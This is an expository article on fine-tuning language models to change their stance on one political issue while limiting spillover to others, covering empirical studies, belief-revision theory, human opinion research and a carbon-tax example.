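# Changing a language model's view on one political issue without changing its other views

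## Why training on one issue moves the others

A language model's answers to political questions usually lean in some direction, and a developer can change that lean by training the model further on a few hundred sample answers that lean differently. Training on one issue usually also shifts the model's answers on others. A model trained on answers favoring low taxes and free markets also moves to the right on criminal justice, schooling and the environment, even when the sample answers cover only economics. Researchers have been measuring this effect since at least 2024, and some have started looking for ways to prevent it.

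### Stances in a program that only produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. No step looks up an opinion. If the model is asked the same question twice, its wording will usually differ, and occasionally its position will too. A model's *stance* on a political question therefore has to be defined statistically, as the position its answers express, measured over many answers and phrasings.

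A model's measured political position can also depend on the language of the questions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models in English, Spanish and French on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, and averaged four runs for each placement. All five models scored as economically left in all three languages, but their exact positions varied with the language, for some models much more than for others.

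*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) lists a stance, meaning a position in a debate, and a leaning on a left–right spectrum as separate things that researchers call ideology. Most of the experiments below measure the average lean of a model's answers within a broad topic such as crime or the economy, which is coarser than a stance. A model could keep its average lean on crime and still reverse its position on bail.

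*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small set of example questions and answers. For each example, the training program slightly changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the sample answer more probable. The model uses the same weights to answer every other question, so the change can also alter those answers. Ordinary fine-tuning has no term in its objective for them, so it doesn't correct these side effects.

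LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over answers is from another, so it is a natural way to measure how far a model has drifted from the *original model*, meaning the model before stance training. An LLM judge is a language model that scores the political lean of another model's answers.

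When someone wants to change a model's view on only one question, the *target issue*, the *target shift* should be large and the *off-target shift* small. The target shift is the change in measured stance on the target issue, and the off-target shift is the change on all other issues. Either goal is easy to achieve alone, since training on a partisan dataset produces a large target shift and leaving the model untouched produces no off-target shift. Some off-target shift is reasonable, because the logic or evidence of the target issue affects the answers to some other questions, called *linked issues*. For example, a model that comes to favor a carbon tax would be inconsistent if it still argued that carbon should have no price. The model's stance on *protected issues* should stay the same, and any change that training causes there is *spillover*.

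Most reasons for wanting to change only one of a model's views are ordinary. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites work that found that models lean left on some topics and right on others. A developer who finds one slanted answer may want to correct only that answer. A tenants' association may want its assistant to defend the association's policy on rent control without adopting a view on abortion.

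### The early finding

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained models on one political topic at a time and tested them on the others. Their dataset, IdeoINST, holds about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They started from Pew Research survey questions and had GPT-4 generate more, then write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. After filtering out training questions that touched any of the other five topics, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from one topic and one political side.

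GPT-4 judged each answer as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1). A model's score on a topic is the average over that topic's questions, so a shift can range from −2 to +2. After right-leaning training on race, GPT-3.5's score on science rose by 0.86, from a moderately left-leaning −0.52 to a right-leaning +0.34. The table compares the shift on each topic after right-leaning training on that topic with the average shift after right-leaning training on one of the other five.

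| Topic tested | GPT-3.5, same topic | GPT-3.5, other topics | Llama-2-7B, same topic | Llama-2-7B, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | +1.03 | +0.91 | +0.92 | +0.30 |
| Economy and inequality | +1.72 | +1.55 | +1.54 | +1.03 |
| Gender and sexuality | +1.34 | +1.27 | +1.12 | +0.74 |
| Immigration | +1.16 | +1.06 | +0.90 | +0.14 |
| Race | +1.51 | +1.45 | +1.34 | +0.96 |
| Science | +0.94 | +0.85 | +0.34 | +0.09 |

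The training topic hardly mattered for GPT-3.5. A model trained on crime moved further on science (+1.02) than one trained on science. Llama-2's shifts were less uniform. Its answers on immigration and science mostly stayed the same unless it was trained on those topics, and right-leaning training on immigration moved its answers on crime slightly to the left, by 0.20. Later runs on Mistral-7B and Alpaca-7B, using three of the six topics as training data, again produced large rightward shifts across topics.

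Left-leaning training produced smaller shifts, but this is weak evidence that it is less effective. GPT-3.5 started at −0.85 on gender, so it could move at most 0.15 further left before reaching the end of the scale at −1.

The sizes of these effects may be overstated. Before each question, the test prompt asked the model for "a response that reflects a distinct political ideology", which ordinary users don't do. This pushes the model to pick a side, and a model just trained on right-leaning answers will probably pick the right. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it could have favored answers phrased like its own. Chen and colleagues checked for this second problem. Three human annotators agreed well with GPT-4's labels, and the models moved in the expected directions on the Political Compass, which was scored by its own algorithm. The spread across topics looks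 real, but it is hard to tell from this experiment how large it would be under neutral questioning.

### Two hundred answers about economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used a newer model, GPT-4.1, and much milder material. They wrote 200 economics questions and had each answered in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced version, in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favors taxing consumption and warns about the costs of taxing capital, while the left-leaning one favors taxing capital gains and wealth. Keyword filters and a manual review kept other topics out.

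An LLM judge, again GPT-4.1, scored answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a question is the fine-tuned model's mean score over repeated answers minus the original model's mean score:

Δ = s̄(fine-tuned) − s̄(original)

A negative Δ means a move to the right. Graham and colleagues tested each model on economics questions held out of the training set and on ten categories that the training never covered. They later reran the evaluation with five answers per question, and the table gives both sets of figures.

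| Category | Right-leaning training | Rerun | Left-leaning training | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (held out) | −0.26 | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.26 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | −0.32 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.26 | −0.23 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Environment and nature | −0.32 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Science and technology | −0.17 | −0.18 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Moral foundations | −0.17 | −0.15 | +0.17 | +0.16 |
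| History before 1900 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Health and medicine | −0.13 | −0.17 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| Education philosophy | −0.19 | −0.21 | +0.20 | +0.19 |
| Personal relationships | −0.23 | −0.19 | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.13 | +0.21 | +0.20 |
| Mean of the ten | −0.21 | −0.20 | +0.21 | +0.19 |

The off-target shift is between three quarters and nine tenths of the target shift, depending on the run and whether the training leaned left or right. After right-leaning training, views on criminal justice moved more than views on economics. Some of this may be legitimate movement on linked issues, since views about markets bear on environmental regulation, but that explanation is hard to extend to cultural taste.

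To check whether any fine-tuning would produce such numbers, Graham and colleagues included a negative control of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Scores on these questions barely moved. They also ran a test without the judge, in which the models had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option on 159 questions. The model with right-leaning training picked the left-coded option 23% of the time, and the one with left-leaning training picked it 84% of the time.

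The shift was less even across subjects on OpinionsQA than in the judged categories. OpinionsQA is an outside set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, and its score compares the model's probabilities over the answer options with the answers that Democrats and Republicans gave. The original GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats by 0.047. Right-leaning economics training cut that to 0.008, and left-leaning training raised it to 0.072. Most of the change was in a few subjects. On the 2020 questions about guns, the two trained models ended up 0.24 apart, more than on economic inequality (0.14), but on race, automation and trust in science they scored almost the same. Someone who checked only the race questions would have concluded that the economics training had not affected the model's other views.

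The replication on a second model is weaker evidence than it first appears. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, with LoRA on the same data. On the judged measure, the mean shift was −0.04 after right-leaning training and +0.09 after left-leaning training, and the hobby questions stayed within 0.015 of their original score. But balanced economics answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning ones did, so the small rightward shift on this measure cannot count as evidence that right-leaning content spreads. The forced-choice test better separates the effects of right-leaning and balanced training. The share of left-coded picks fell from 39% to 21% after right-leaning training, but only to 32% after balanced training. Spillover seems to happen in Gemma, but its size depends heavily on the measure. Neither model is a reasoning model,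 and Graham and colleagues tried only ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

A developer can shift a model's views on unrelated issues without any political aim. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict, written in the voice of a human-resources consultant who favors structural explanations, moved it left by an average of 0.15 across the unrelated categories. Mixing in generic assistant data reduced the spillover from the economics sets but didn't eliminate it. Some of the trained models also gave extreme answers to open questions about ethnic groups.

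Training on one topic tends to shift a model less on more distant topics. An ICML 2026 workshop study, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, then tested them with direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a practical task that measures gender bias. The shifts "diminish with semantic distance", but they still appeared in the practical task. This is consistent with the economics experiment in that answers about hobbies barely changed, but it doesn't match the ordering within that experiment's ten categories, where answers about relationships moved about as much as answers about science.

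The workshop study had a different result in its second arm, where models trained on synthetic documents presenting facts about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Sentiment changed on directly related questions, but tangential questions and practical tasks showed no effect. Training on statements of preference apparently affects a wider range of responses than training on facts does. However, the arms also differed in topics and data format, so the comparison is only suggestive.

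### A shared direction or an inferred author

One explanation of spillover is that a model's answers on many issues depend on a shared political direction in its activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent text as the model processes it, and many concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. In that case, a small weight change that makes right-leaning answers on economics probable would push the model along the shared direction and shift its answers on the other issues too. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open models to write as each of 552 US politicians and fitted simple linear predictors to the activations. The best predictors' rankings of held-out politicians from liberal to conservative had a correlation of about 0.85 with a standard measure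 based on voting records. The same predictors, without refitting, also tracked the slant of news outlets, and pushing activations along the corresponding directions made the models' answers more liberal or more conservative. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a comparable partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 congressional tweets, and pushing activations along it reversed the model's position on Medicare for All and the minimum wage. Neither study trained a model to take a stance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, did compare models after political fine-tuning, and identified some neurons that affect stance on every topic and others that mostly affect one.

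The other explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model write as a particular kind of person on every subject. A model learns from text by many authors, whose opinions on different issues are correlated, and two hundred confident answers against taxing capital suggest a certain kind of economist. Prompting experiments show that models learn such correlations. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), business personas moved answers to the economic right and personas connected with history moved them left. Graham and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained models. When they rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in the usual chatbot tone but kept the content, the mean shift on the ten unrelated categories fell from 0.20 to about 0.13. Content alone would not predict that drop, but a chatbot's tone suggests a less opinionated author. They also trained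 a model on snobbish praise of classical music. It moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) and left on the environment (+0.08) and non-Western politics (+0.10). That mix is plausible for a snobbish music professor, but it would be odd if training only moved the model along a single left–right line.

Neither the single-axis account nor the persona account explains every result. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained a model to prefer either coastal or Southern teams, expecting one version to become liberal and the other conservative. Both versions moved well away from the original model's political beliefs, but in similar ways and with no clear lean. This is hard to explain with a single axis or with any obvious guess about the persona. The single-axis account has other problems. Tam removed the partisan direction and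 still found slanted answers on some prompts, and *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) treats political opinion as several separable dimensions. The persona account has trouble with a small oddity in the economics experiment. After left-leaning training, GPT-4.1 chose "left" more often when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road. A link between the political and literal senses of the word would explain this better than a left-wing persona would, although Graham and colleagues suspect that the effect is shallow.

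The two explanations may describe one process at different levels. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that prompting a model to adopt a liberal or a conservative viewpoint reorganizes its internal representations of ordinary words, so an inferred author could set the internal direction. Behavior alone will not show whether this happens. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) found that political framings in a prompt move models along several axes together. An account based on internal directions would predict this, but the paper states that the pattern does not identify the mechanism.

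The accounts suggest different ways to confine a change. If a shared direction carries the spillover, confining the change would mean finding that direction and keeping the training from using it. If the model is inferring an author, it would mean using sample answers that reveal less about who wrote them. The chatbot-toned answers produced weaker spillover, which is some evidence that this helps.

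## Deciding which other views may change

Before training a model to support a carbon tax, a developer has to decide which of the model's other answers may change too. If the trained model also becomes more supportive of congestion charges, that could be spillover or a reasonable consequence of the new stance. Measuring the shift more precisely won't settle which, because the answer depends on how one position bears on the other. Logicians, philosophers and political scientists have worked on this question for decades. Their evidence comes from proofs, survey experiments on people and, in one case, editing single facts in a small language model, but none of it comes from training models on political stances.

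### Four ties between positions

One position *entails* another if accepting the first and rejecting the second would be a contradiction. "The government should tax carbon emissions" entails "Emitting carbon should cost something." *Evidential support* is weaker. Someone who favors a carbon tax probably thinks it would cut emissions cheaply, but they might want only the revenue. Two positions can also *share a premise*. The idea that people should pay for the harm they cause others counts in favor of both a carbon tax and a congestion charge. Other positions merely *co-occur in party platforms*, as support for a carbon tax and support for same-sex marriage do in the United States.

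Simple probability shows what each tie requires. Call the target position A and another position B. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.41, and training raises the probability of A to 0.8.

If A entails B, then B is true whenever A is, so P(B) must be at least P(A). The original probabilities meet this condition, but 0.8 for A and 0.41 for B do not, and changing the model's other beliefs cannot fix that. A developer who raises A to 0.8 while protecting B at 0.41 is therefore requiring the model to have incoherent beliefs.

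If A only supports B, the result depends on two conditional probabilities. Let P(B|A), the probability of B supposing that A is true, be 0.9, and let P(B|not A) be 0.2. Then:

Before training: P(B) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41

After training: P(B) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The shift in P(B) equals the gap between the two conditional probabilities times the shift in P(A), here 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. P(B) can stay at 0.41 only if the conditional probabilities change. Even if P(B|not A) fell to zero, P(B|A) could be at most 0.41 / 0.8, or about 0.51. A model that used to treat B as very likely given A would now give it about even odds at most. Keeping P(B) fixed therefore changes the model's view of how A bears on B, and a test that measures only P(B) would miss this.

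When A and B share a premise, whether B should change depends on why A became more probable. Suppose a model gives the premise a probability of 0.5. If the premise is true, the model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.7; if it is false, 0.1 and 0.12. A and B have no other connection. These figures again produce overall probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.41 for B. If A rises to 0.8 and the training gives no reason, the premise rises to about 0.74 and B to about 0.55. But if the training gives a reason unrelated to the premise, such as a cheap new way to collect the tax, A can reach 0.8 while the premise stays at 0.5 and B at 0.41. The developer chooses the reasons given in the sample answers, and so partly determines whether B should change.

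If A and B are independent, P(B|A) and P(B|not A) are both 0.41. The gap is zero and nothing needs to move.

### Minimal change

Probabilities describe how strongly someone believes each claim, but they don't determine which belief to give up when a new one contradicts several old ones taken together. The standard theory of that problem is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply. To *revise* the set by a new sentence, one first removes enough to stop the set from implying the new sentence's negation, aiming to lose as little as possible, then adds the new sentence and everything the enlarged set implies.

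There are usually several ways to revise a set of beliefs to fit new information. In *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, Parikh (1999) describes someone who believes that the country Saturnia is hot and the country Urania is cold, then learns that their climates are very similar. This person must give up one of the two beliefs, but the AGM axioms don't determine which.

A model might oppose a carbon tax because it believes that the tax would cost poor households the most and that governments should never adopt such taxes. To support the tax, it must give up at least one of these beliefs. If it gives up the factual claim, the change mostly affects its views on the carbon tax. If it gives up the principle, it may also stop objecting to high sales taxes. The AGM theory of belief revision permits either change.

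Choosing between them requires a ranking that the theory doesn't supply. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes one version, *epistemic entrenchment*, in which beliefs with more explanatory power and informational value are given up last. General laws normally outrank single facts, so this ranking would tend to keep the principle and drop the claim about poor households. A developer can most naturally express such a ranking in the sample answers. An answer that explains how a rebate would leave poor households better off gives the model a way to accept the tax and keep the principle. Testing would have to show whether fine-tuning changes the model's views in this way.

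Parikh points out that the basic AGM axioms also allow a "trivial update". When a new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, this update discards all the old beliefs and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. A model changed to support the carbon tax could therefore lose all its views on abortion and still satisfy the axioms.

Parikh's remedy is close to a formal definition of confinement. Suppose that the vocabulary of a set of beliefs T divides into two parts, L₁ and L₂, with no terms in common, and that T consists of the consequences of one sentence A in L₁ and another sentence B in L₂. Then T *splits* between L₁ and L₂. Parikh's axiom P requires that, for any new sentence C in L₁,

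T ∗ C = (Con(A) ∗′ C) + B

Here ∗ is revision, ∗′ is revision within L₁ alone, Con(A) is the set of all consequences of A, and + adds a sentence along with what follows from it. Under this axiom, revision changes only the part of the beliefs that the new information is about. Parikh proved that some revision procedures satisfy the axiom together with the six basic AGM axioms, and that every set of beliefs has a single finest division into unrelated parts. The axiom adds a real constraint, because the standard AGM construction can violate it, as Kourousias and Makinson (2007) note in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*.

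A single connecting belief is enough to remove the protection. Someone who believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful should still believe Barbara is rich after finding that Susan isn't beautiful. But if they also believe that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, the discovery may give them reason to doubt that Barbara is rich. A political principle such as "governments should leave markets alone" connects views on carbon, wages and rents in the same way. If a language model holds that principle, axiom P doesn't protect its views on wages when its view on carbon changes. The more a language model's political views depend on general principles, the fewer of them a developer has logical grounds to keep fixed.

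The division also depends on which sentences count as basic. In Parikh's example, a parent believes that two children, Vikram and Uma, are out together. On learning that Uma is home, the parent might still believe that they are together and conclude that Vikram is home too. Similarly, training a model to support a tax on carbon dioxide may force a change in either its view on methane or its view that the two gases deserve equal treatment, and logic doesn't determine which one the developer should keep.

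### Revising beliefs in a language model

These theories assume an agent that already has definite beliefs and reasons perfectly. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems with applying them to language models. The paper is about *model editing*, which changes a model's answer to one factual question, usually through a small change to its weights. Several of the problems also apply to changing a model's stances.

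How much B should change when A changes depends on the agent's background beliefs, so two agents can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The relevant conditional probabilities are therefore the model's own, which may differ from those of the person listing which views may change.

A change also often leaves several possibilities open, so there may be no correct direction for the model's view on a linked issue to move. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be citizens of the same country, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. Likewise, a model that comes to favor a carbon tax could want the tax to replace fuel-efficiency rules or to supplement them.

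Even when it is clear which way a related view should move, people find it hard to say how far. Hase and colleagues ask how much more or less likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous once we learn that it is a vertebrate. Experts could reasonably disagree, and if their estimates fall into two clusters, an average would represent neither. Links between political views are presumably harder to estimate, since reviewers will often disagree along party lines. Vague wording makes this worse. Hase and colleagues give an example from an editing dataset, the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. People can agree about every household's finances and still dispute that claim.

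Hase and colleagues measured how well a model's probabilities after an edit match the evidence, in a setting where they could compute the right answer. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial sentences about people and things. Some facts made others likely; for example, where someone studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers then edited single facts with LoRA and compared the model's probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner that had seen the same sentences.

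The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited question. When the edit should also have changed its answer to another question about the same subject, the model was right only 1% of the time. Its answers about other subjects hardly changed.

Editing a fact changed too little, which is nearly the reverse of the spillover that Graham and colleagues found after training GPT-4.1 to take a stance on economics. The comparison is loose, because a tiny model with one edited sentence differs in almost every way from GPT-4.1 trained on 200 argued answers. Still, it suggests that a method that confines a change well may also fail to carry it to linked issues. A developer who wants a linked answer to change may have to include that answer in the training data.

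### What happens when people change their minds

Human opinion is an obvious place to look for a standard. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse called the connections between a person's political opinions *constraint* and distinguished two kinds. *Static constraint* is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. *Dynamic constraint* is how far a change in one opinion forces changes in others. Converse argued that ordinary voters have little of either. In a passage reprinted in Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015), he wrote that only a tiny share of any population shapes wide-ranging beliefs into apparently logical wholes. If so, most people get their package of opinions from others.

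Researchers have studied static constraint far more than dynamic constraint, because studying dynamic constraint requires changing one opinion without directly affecting the rest. Coppock and Green (2022) did this in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* by giving people newspaper opinion pieces. Each piece argued a libertarian position on one of four topics: transport infrastructure, a flat tax, veterans' health care or the financial industry. All four criticized government waste or interference in markets, so a reader could plausibly apply a premise from one topic to another. Participants then answered four questions on each topic. The experiment used two online samples, from Mechanical Turk and Lucid, and an elite sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and finance workers. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

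| Sample | Participants | Correlation of answers across topics | Effect on the article's topic | Effect on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 |

Of the 48 effects on the articles' own topics, 39 were statistically significant, compared with nine of the 144 effects on other topics. None of those nine remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Across the pooled samples, the average effect on other topics was 1.4% of the effect on the article's topic, with a confidence interval from −8% to 6%. The elite participants started with more consistent opinions, but changing one opinion didn't change the others.

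Changing one opinion had little effect on others even when they were more closely related. In another experiment, mentioning employers' "deeply held religious convictions" increased support for letting them refuse to hire gay men and lesbians by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. It did not significantly increase support for letting officials with religious objections refuse marriage licenses to same-sex couples, although the two opinions were correlated. In a third experiment, a graph that made inequality appear to rise steeply added about 25 percentage points to the share of people who believed it had risen, but barely changed people's views of whether the economic system is fair.

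There are exceptions. Coppock and Green cite a canvassing study in which conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. They also found that people became more consistent when someone pointed out a contradiction. Among participants who wanted smaller government but more spending on education, those told that these views conflicted went on to favor less spending in other areas. Coppock and Green suggest that politicians have consistent opinions partly because colleagues and commentators criticize them whenever they deviate. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* discusses a different explanation, "cognitive intractability", which is that working out what a new belief implies for all the others is too demanding.

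The samples were not representative, and a single article is a mild intervention compared with fine-tuning. Perhaps the people it persuaded were also those whose opinions were least connected. Still, people's political views mostly didn't shift together in these experiments, which makes it much harder to excuse a model that shifts on criminal justice after training on economics by saying that people do the same. But people's behavior is not a standard of coherence. Someone who becomes convinced that inequality is soaring and doesn't reconsider whether the economy is fair may have changed their mind too little.

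### Party lines as evidence

People's opinions on different issues are often correlated, even if changing one opinion doesn't change the others. Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, argues that many of the issues that divide American parties are *orthogonal*, meaning that a position on one doesn't commit anyone to a position on another. The nine examples include taxing carbon emissions, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control and immigration. In a survey of 406 people, answers on the carbon tax and on same-sex marriage nevertheless had a correlation of 0.381, and one underlying factor explained 44.2% of the variation across all nine issues.

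Joshi argues that a shared premise, such as a special concern for the worst off, doesn't explain the pattern, because what the premise implies on each issue depends on a separate factual dispute. Someone who cares most about the poor will support a higher minimum wage if they think it raises poor workers' incomes, and oppose it if they think it puts those workers out of work. The same person could support or oppose affirmative action, depending on whether they think it helps its intended beneficiaries. Joshi allows that religious principles may connect abortion with same-sex marriage, so the argument doesn't make every pair of issues orthogonal.

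In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden replies that the packages themselves can be evidence. Hedden also argues that Joshi's definition of orthogonality needs revising, because supporting public health care doesn't strictly commit anyone to supporting public education, yet the two views are clearly related. Hedden proposes that two claims are orthogonal if they are probabilistically independent given the direct evidence about each, leaving aside evidence about who believes what.

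Packages of views matter for that second kind of evidence. Hedden imagines a large population in which some people copy all their answers from an opinion leader, while others think for themselves and are right slightly more often than not on each question. The most common set of answers among the independent thinkers will be the entirely correct one. The copiers form clusters around their leaders. So if there are two clusters, one of them probably has the correct set of answers. If the clusters disagree on both the carbon tax and abortion, anyone who becomes 80% confident in one cluster's view of the carbon tax should become about 80% confident in its view of abortion as well. On these assumptions, full spillover between orthogonal issues would be rational.

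I would not remove issues from a protected list because of that argument. Hedden suspects that the setup is unrealistic in many respects and grants that the correct cluster needn't be either of the main parties. More importantly, the inference requires evidence that one side is right about the carbon tax, and a developer's decision that an assistant should support the tax doesn't provide it.

Language models seem especially likely to confuse how often people hold two views together with whether one view justifies the other. A survey correlation helps to predict what a person who supports a carbon tax will think about same-sex marriage, but the case for a carbon tax doesn't make same-sex marriage any more justified. A model that infers an author from its training examples would rely on that correlation. It would be making a good guess about the author's view of same-sex marriage, but it would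 be wrong to treat that guess as a reason to hold the view.

### A belief or a policy for answering

The arguments from probability and logic apply to beliefs, and a model may not have any about carbon taxes. Hase and colleagues describe a view on which a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text, so beliefs belong only to whichever writer it is imitating. On another view, the model is more like a database, and the people who built it are responsible for any inconsistency. Hase and colleagues respond to both views by noting that developers also train models to give truthful, consistent answers. That may be enough for a model to have beliefs of its own, though nobody knows how much effect this training has.

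A stance can exist without a belief behind it. A press officer for a tenants' association can defend rent control all day without revealing much about what they privately think. If a model's stance is likewise a policy for answering, incoherence matters less. The usual argument for coherent probabilities is that agents who have them do better in prediction games such as betting, and an assistant isn't playing such a game when it explains the case for a carbon tax.

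Inconsistency is still a problem, though a smaller one, because people read the answers together. A press officer who supports a carbon tax in one interview and says in the next that emitting carbon should be free has failed at the job, whatever they believe. So the model should still accept whatever the new view entails. Where the new view is only evidence for or against another view, the model may change that other view, within the limits that the probabilities set, but it no longer has to. Its answers about settled facts, such as how much carbon dioxide is in the air, should stay the same, because a spokesperson can only choose which policy to defend.

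This seems the better way to treat most stance training, but fine-tuning changes the same weights whether the developer thinks of the result as a belief or a policy. A developer who wants only a new policy may therefore still alter the model's factual answers. It also matters how the model expresses confidence. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80% confidence in an answer by giving it 80% of the time, or by always giving it with the words "I am 80% sure". Similarly, a model could choose "support" in nearly every multiple-choice test and still describe the question as finely balanced in essays.

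### Sorting the claims around a carbon tax

The target should be one sentence that states who should do what, such as "The national government should tax carbon dioxide emissions." A target like "climate policy" is too broad, because almost any environmental question would count as part of it.

For every other claim, the developer can try to describe a sensible person who accepts the target and rejects the claim. If no such person is possible, the target entails the claim. If such a person is possible but would be surprising, one view is probably evidence for the other, or the two share a premise. To help estimate how strong this connection is, the developer can ask the original model about the claim twice, once supposing that the carbon tax is right and once supposing that it is wrong. The gap between the answers, multiplied by the intended shift in the target, is the most that the model's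 view on the claim may change.

A model told to suppose that a carbon tax is right may start to answer like a typical supporter, and the gap will then include views that supporters tend to share but that don't follow from supporting the tax. Asking the same pair of questions about same-sex marriage, which is unrelated to a carbon tax, gives a rough check. If the supposition changes that answer too, the other gaps are probably too large.

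The table sorts eight claims, assuming that training moves the model from opposing the tax to supporting it.

| Claim | Tie to the target | Category | Permitted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The national government should tax carbon dioxide emissions. | The target itself | Target | Toward support |
| Emitting carbon dioxide should cost something. | Entailment | Linked | Must be at least as strongly supported as the tax |
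| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than regulation. | Evidential support | Linked | May rise, up to the estimated limit |
| Fuel-efficiency standards should end once carbon has a price. | Evidential, direction unclear | Linked | Either way, within a limit |
| Cities should charge drivers to enter crowded centers. | Shared premise | Linked if the sample answers use the premise, otherwise protected | May rise if linked |
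| The government should collect more tax overall. | Mostly party platforms | Protected | None |
| Burning fossil fuels is the main cause of recent warming. | Evidence for the target | Protected | None |
| Same-sex couples should be allowed to marry. | Party platforms | Protected | None |

The claim about overall taxation is the easiest to misclassify because it sounds like a consequence of supporting a new tax. But many people could support the new tax and want the government to use the revenue to cut other taxes. If the developer's sample answers praise the extra revenue, however, overall taxation becomes a linked issue.

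The model's answer on whether fossil fuels cause warming should continue to depend on the science. That claim is strong evidence for the tax, so a Bayesian who learned that the tax was justified would become more confident that the claim is true, but the training examples contain no new evidence about the climate. The comparison with regulation is also partly factual, but it is a forecast that depends on how each policy is designed, so a supporter of the tax has some room to predict that the tax will work better.

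Reviewers with different politics should sort the claims separately and compare results. If they disagree about whether a claim is linked, measuring it and reporting it separately is safer than averaging their judgments. The list also has to be final before training starts, because it is needed for penalties that keep protected answers from changing and for opinion-editing methods that use a graph of related beliefs. In addition, a developer who sorts the claims after seeing the results will be tempted to classify every awkward shift as linked.

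## Measuring the shift and forecasting spillover before training

After sorting the claims around a carbon tax, the developer should turn them into test questions and run them on the original model before any training, to get a baseline for later comparisons. The evidence on measurement below comes from studies of political stances, though several of them only tested finished models. Some of the evidence on forecasting comes from training on general values, whose effects may spread differently from those of training on a single political issue.

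### Building the question set

The test needs questions on the target issue, every linked issue and a wide range of protected issues, plus a control set with no political content. The training data should not contain any of the target questions, because a model can memorize an answer without changing its stance.

Each question also needs a label for every issue it touches. Chen and colleagues removed training questions that touched a second topic but kept such questions in the tests. A test question about crimes committed by immigrants could then count toward the crime score of a model trained on immigration, and part of the measured spillover would be the intended shift on immigration.

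An unchanged political score on control questions rules out a general drift to the left or right, but the model may still have changed in some other way. Graham and colleagues used 46 control questions about hobbies and practical skills, and the political lean of the answers barely moved after economics training. They also put these questions to models trained on food-safety advice and scored the answers from rigorously scientific (0) to credulous (1). Training on accurate advice lowered the scores by 0.27, and training on pseudoscientific advice raised them by 0.59.

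Each question should be asked in more than one phrasing. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 contested issues, using three paraphrases for each issue, and took the majority answer as the stance. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, at least one paraphrase produced the opposite stance. These flips were concentrated in a few issues. Eight of the nine models were inconsistent about which side is justified in Kashmir, but none were about equal rights for women. A developer should find out before training which issues the original model is inconsistent on, because a later change on those issues may mean little. Averaging the answers across paraphrases is also better than taking the majority, which would miss a model's shift from supporting a policy in two phrasings out of three to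 supporting it in all three.

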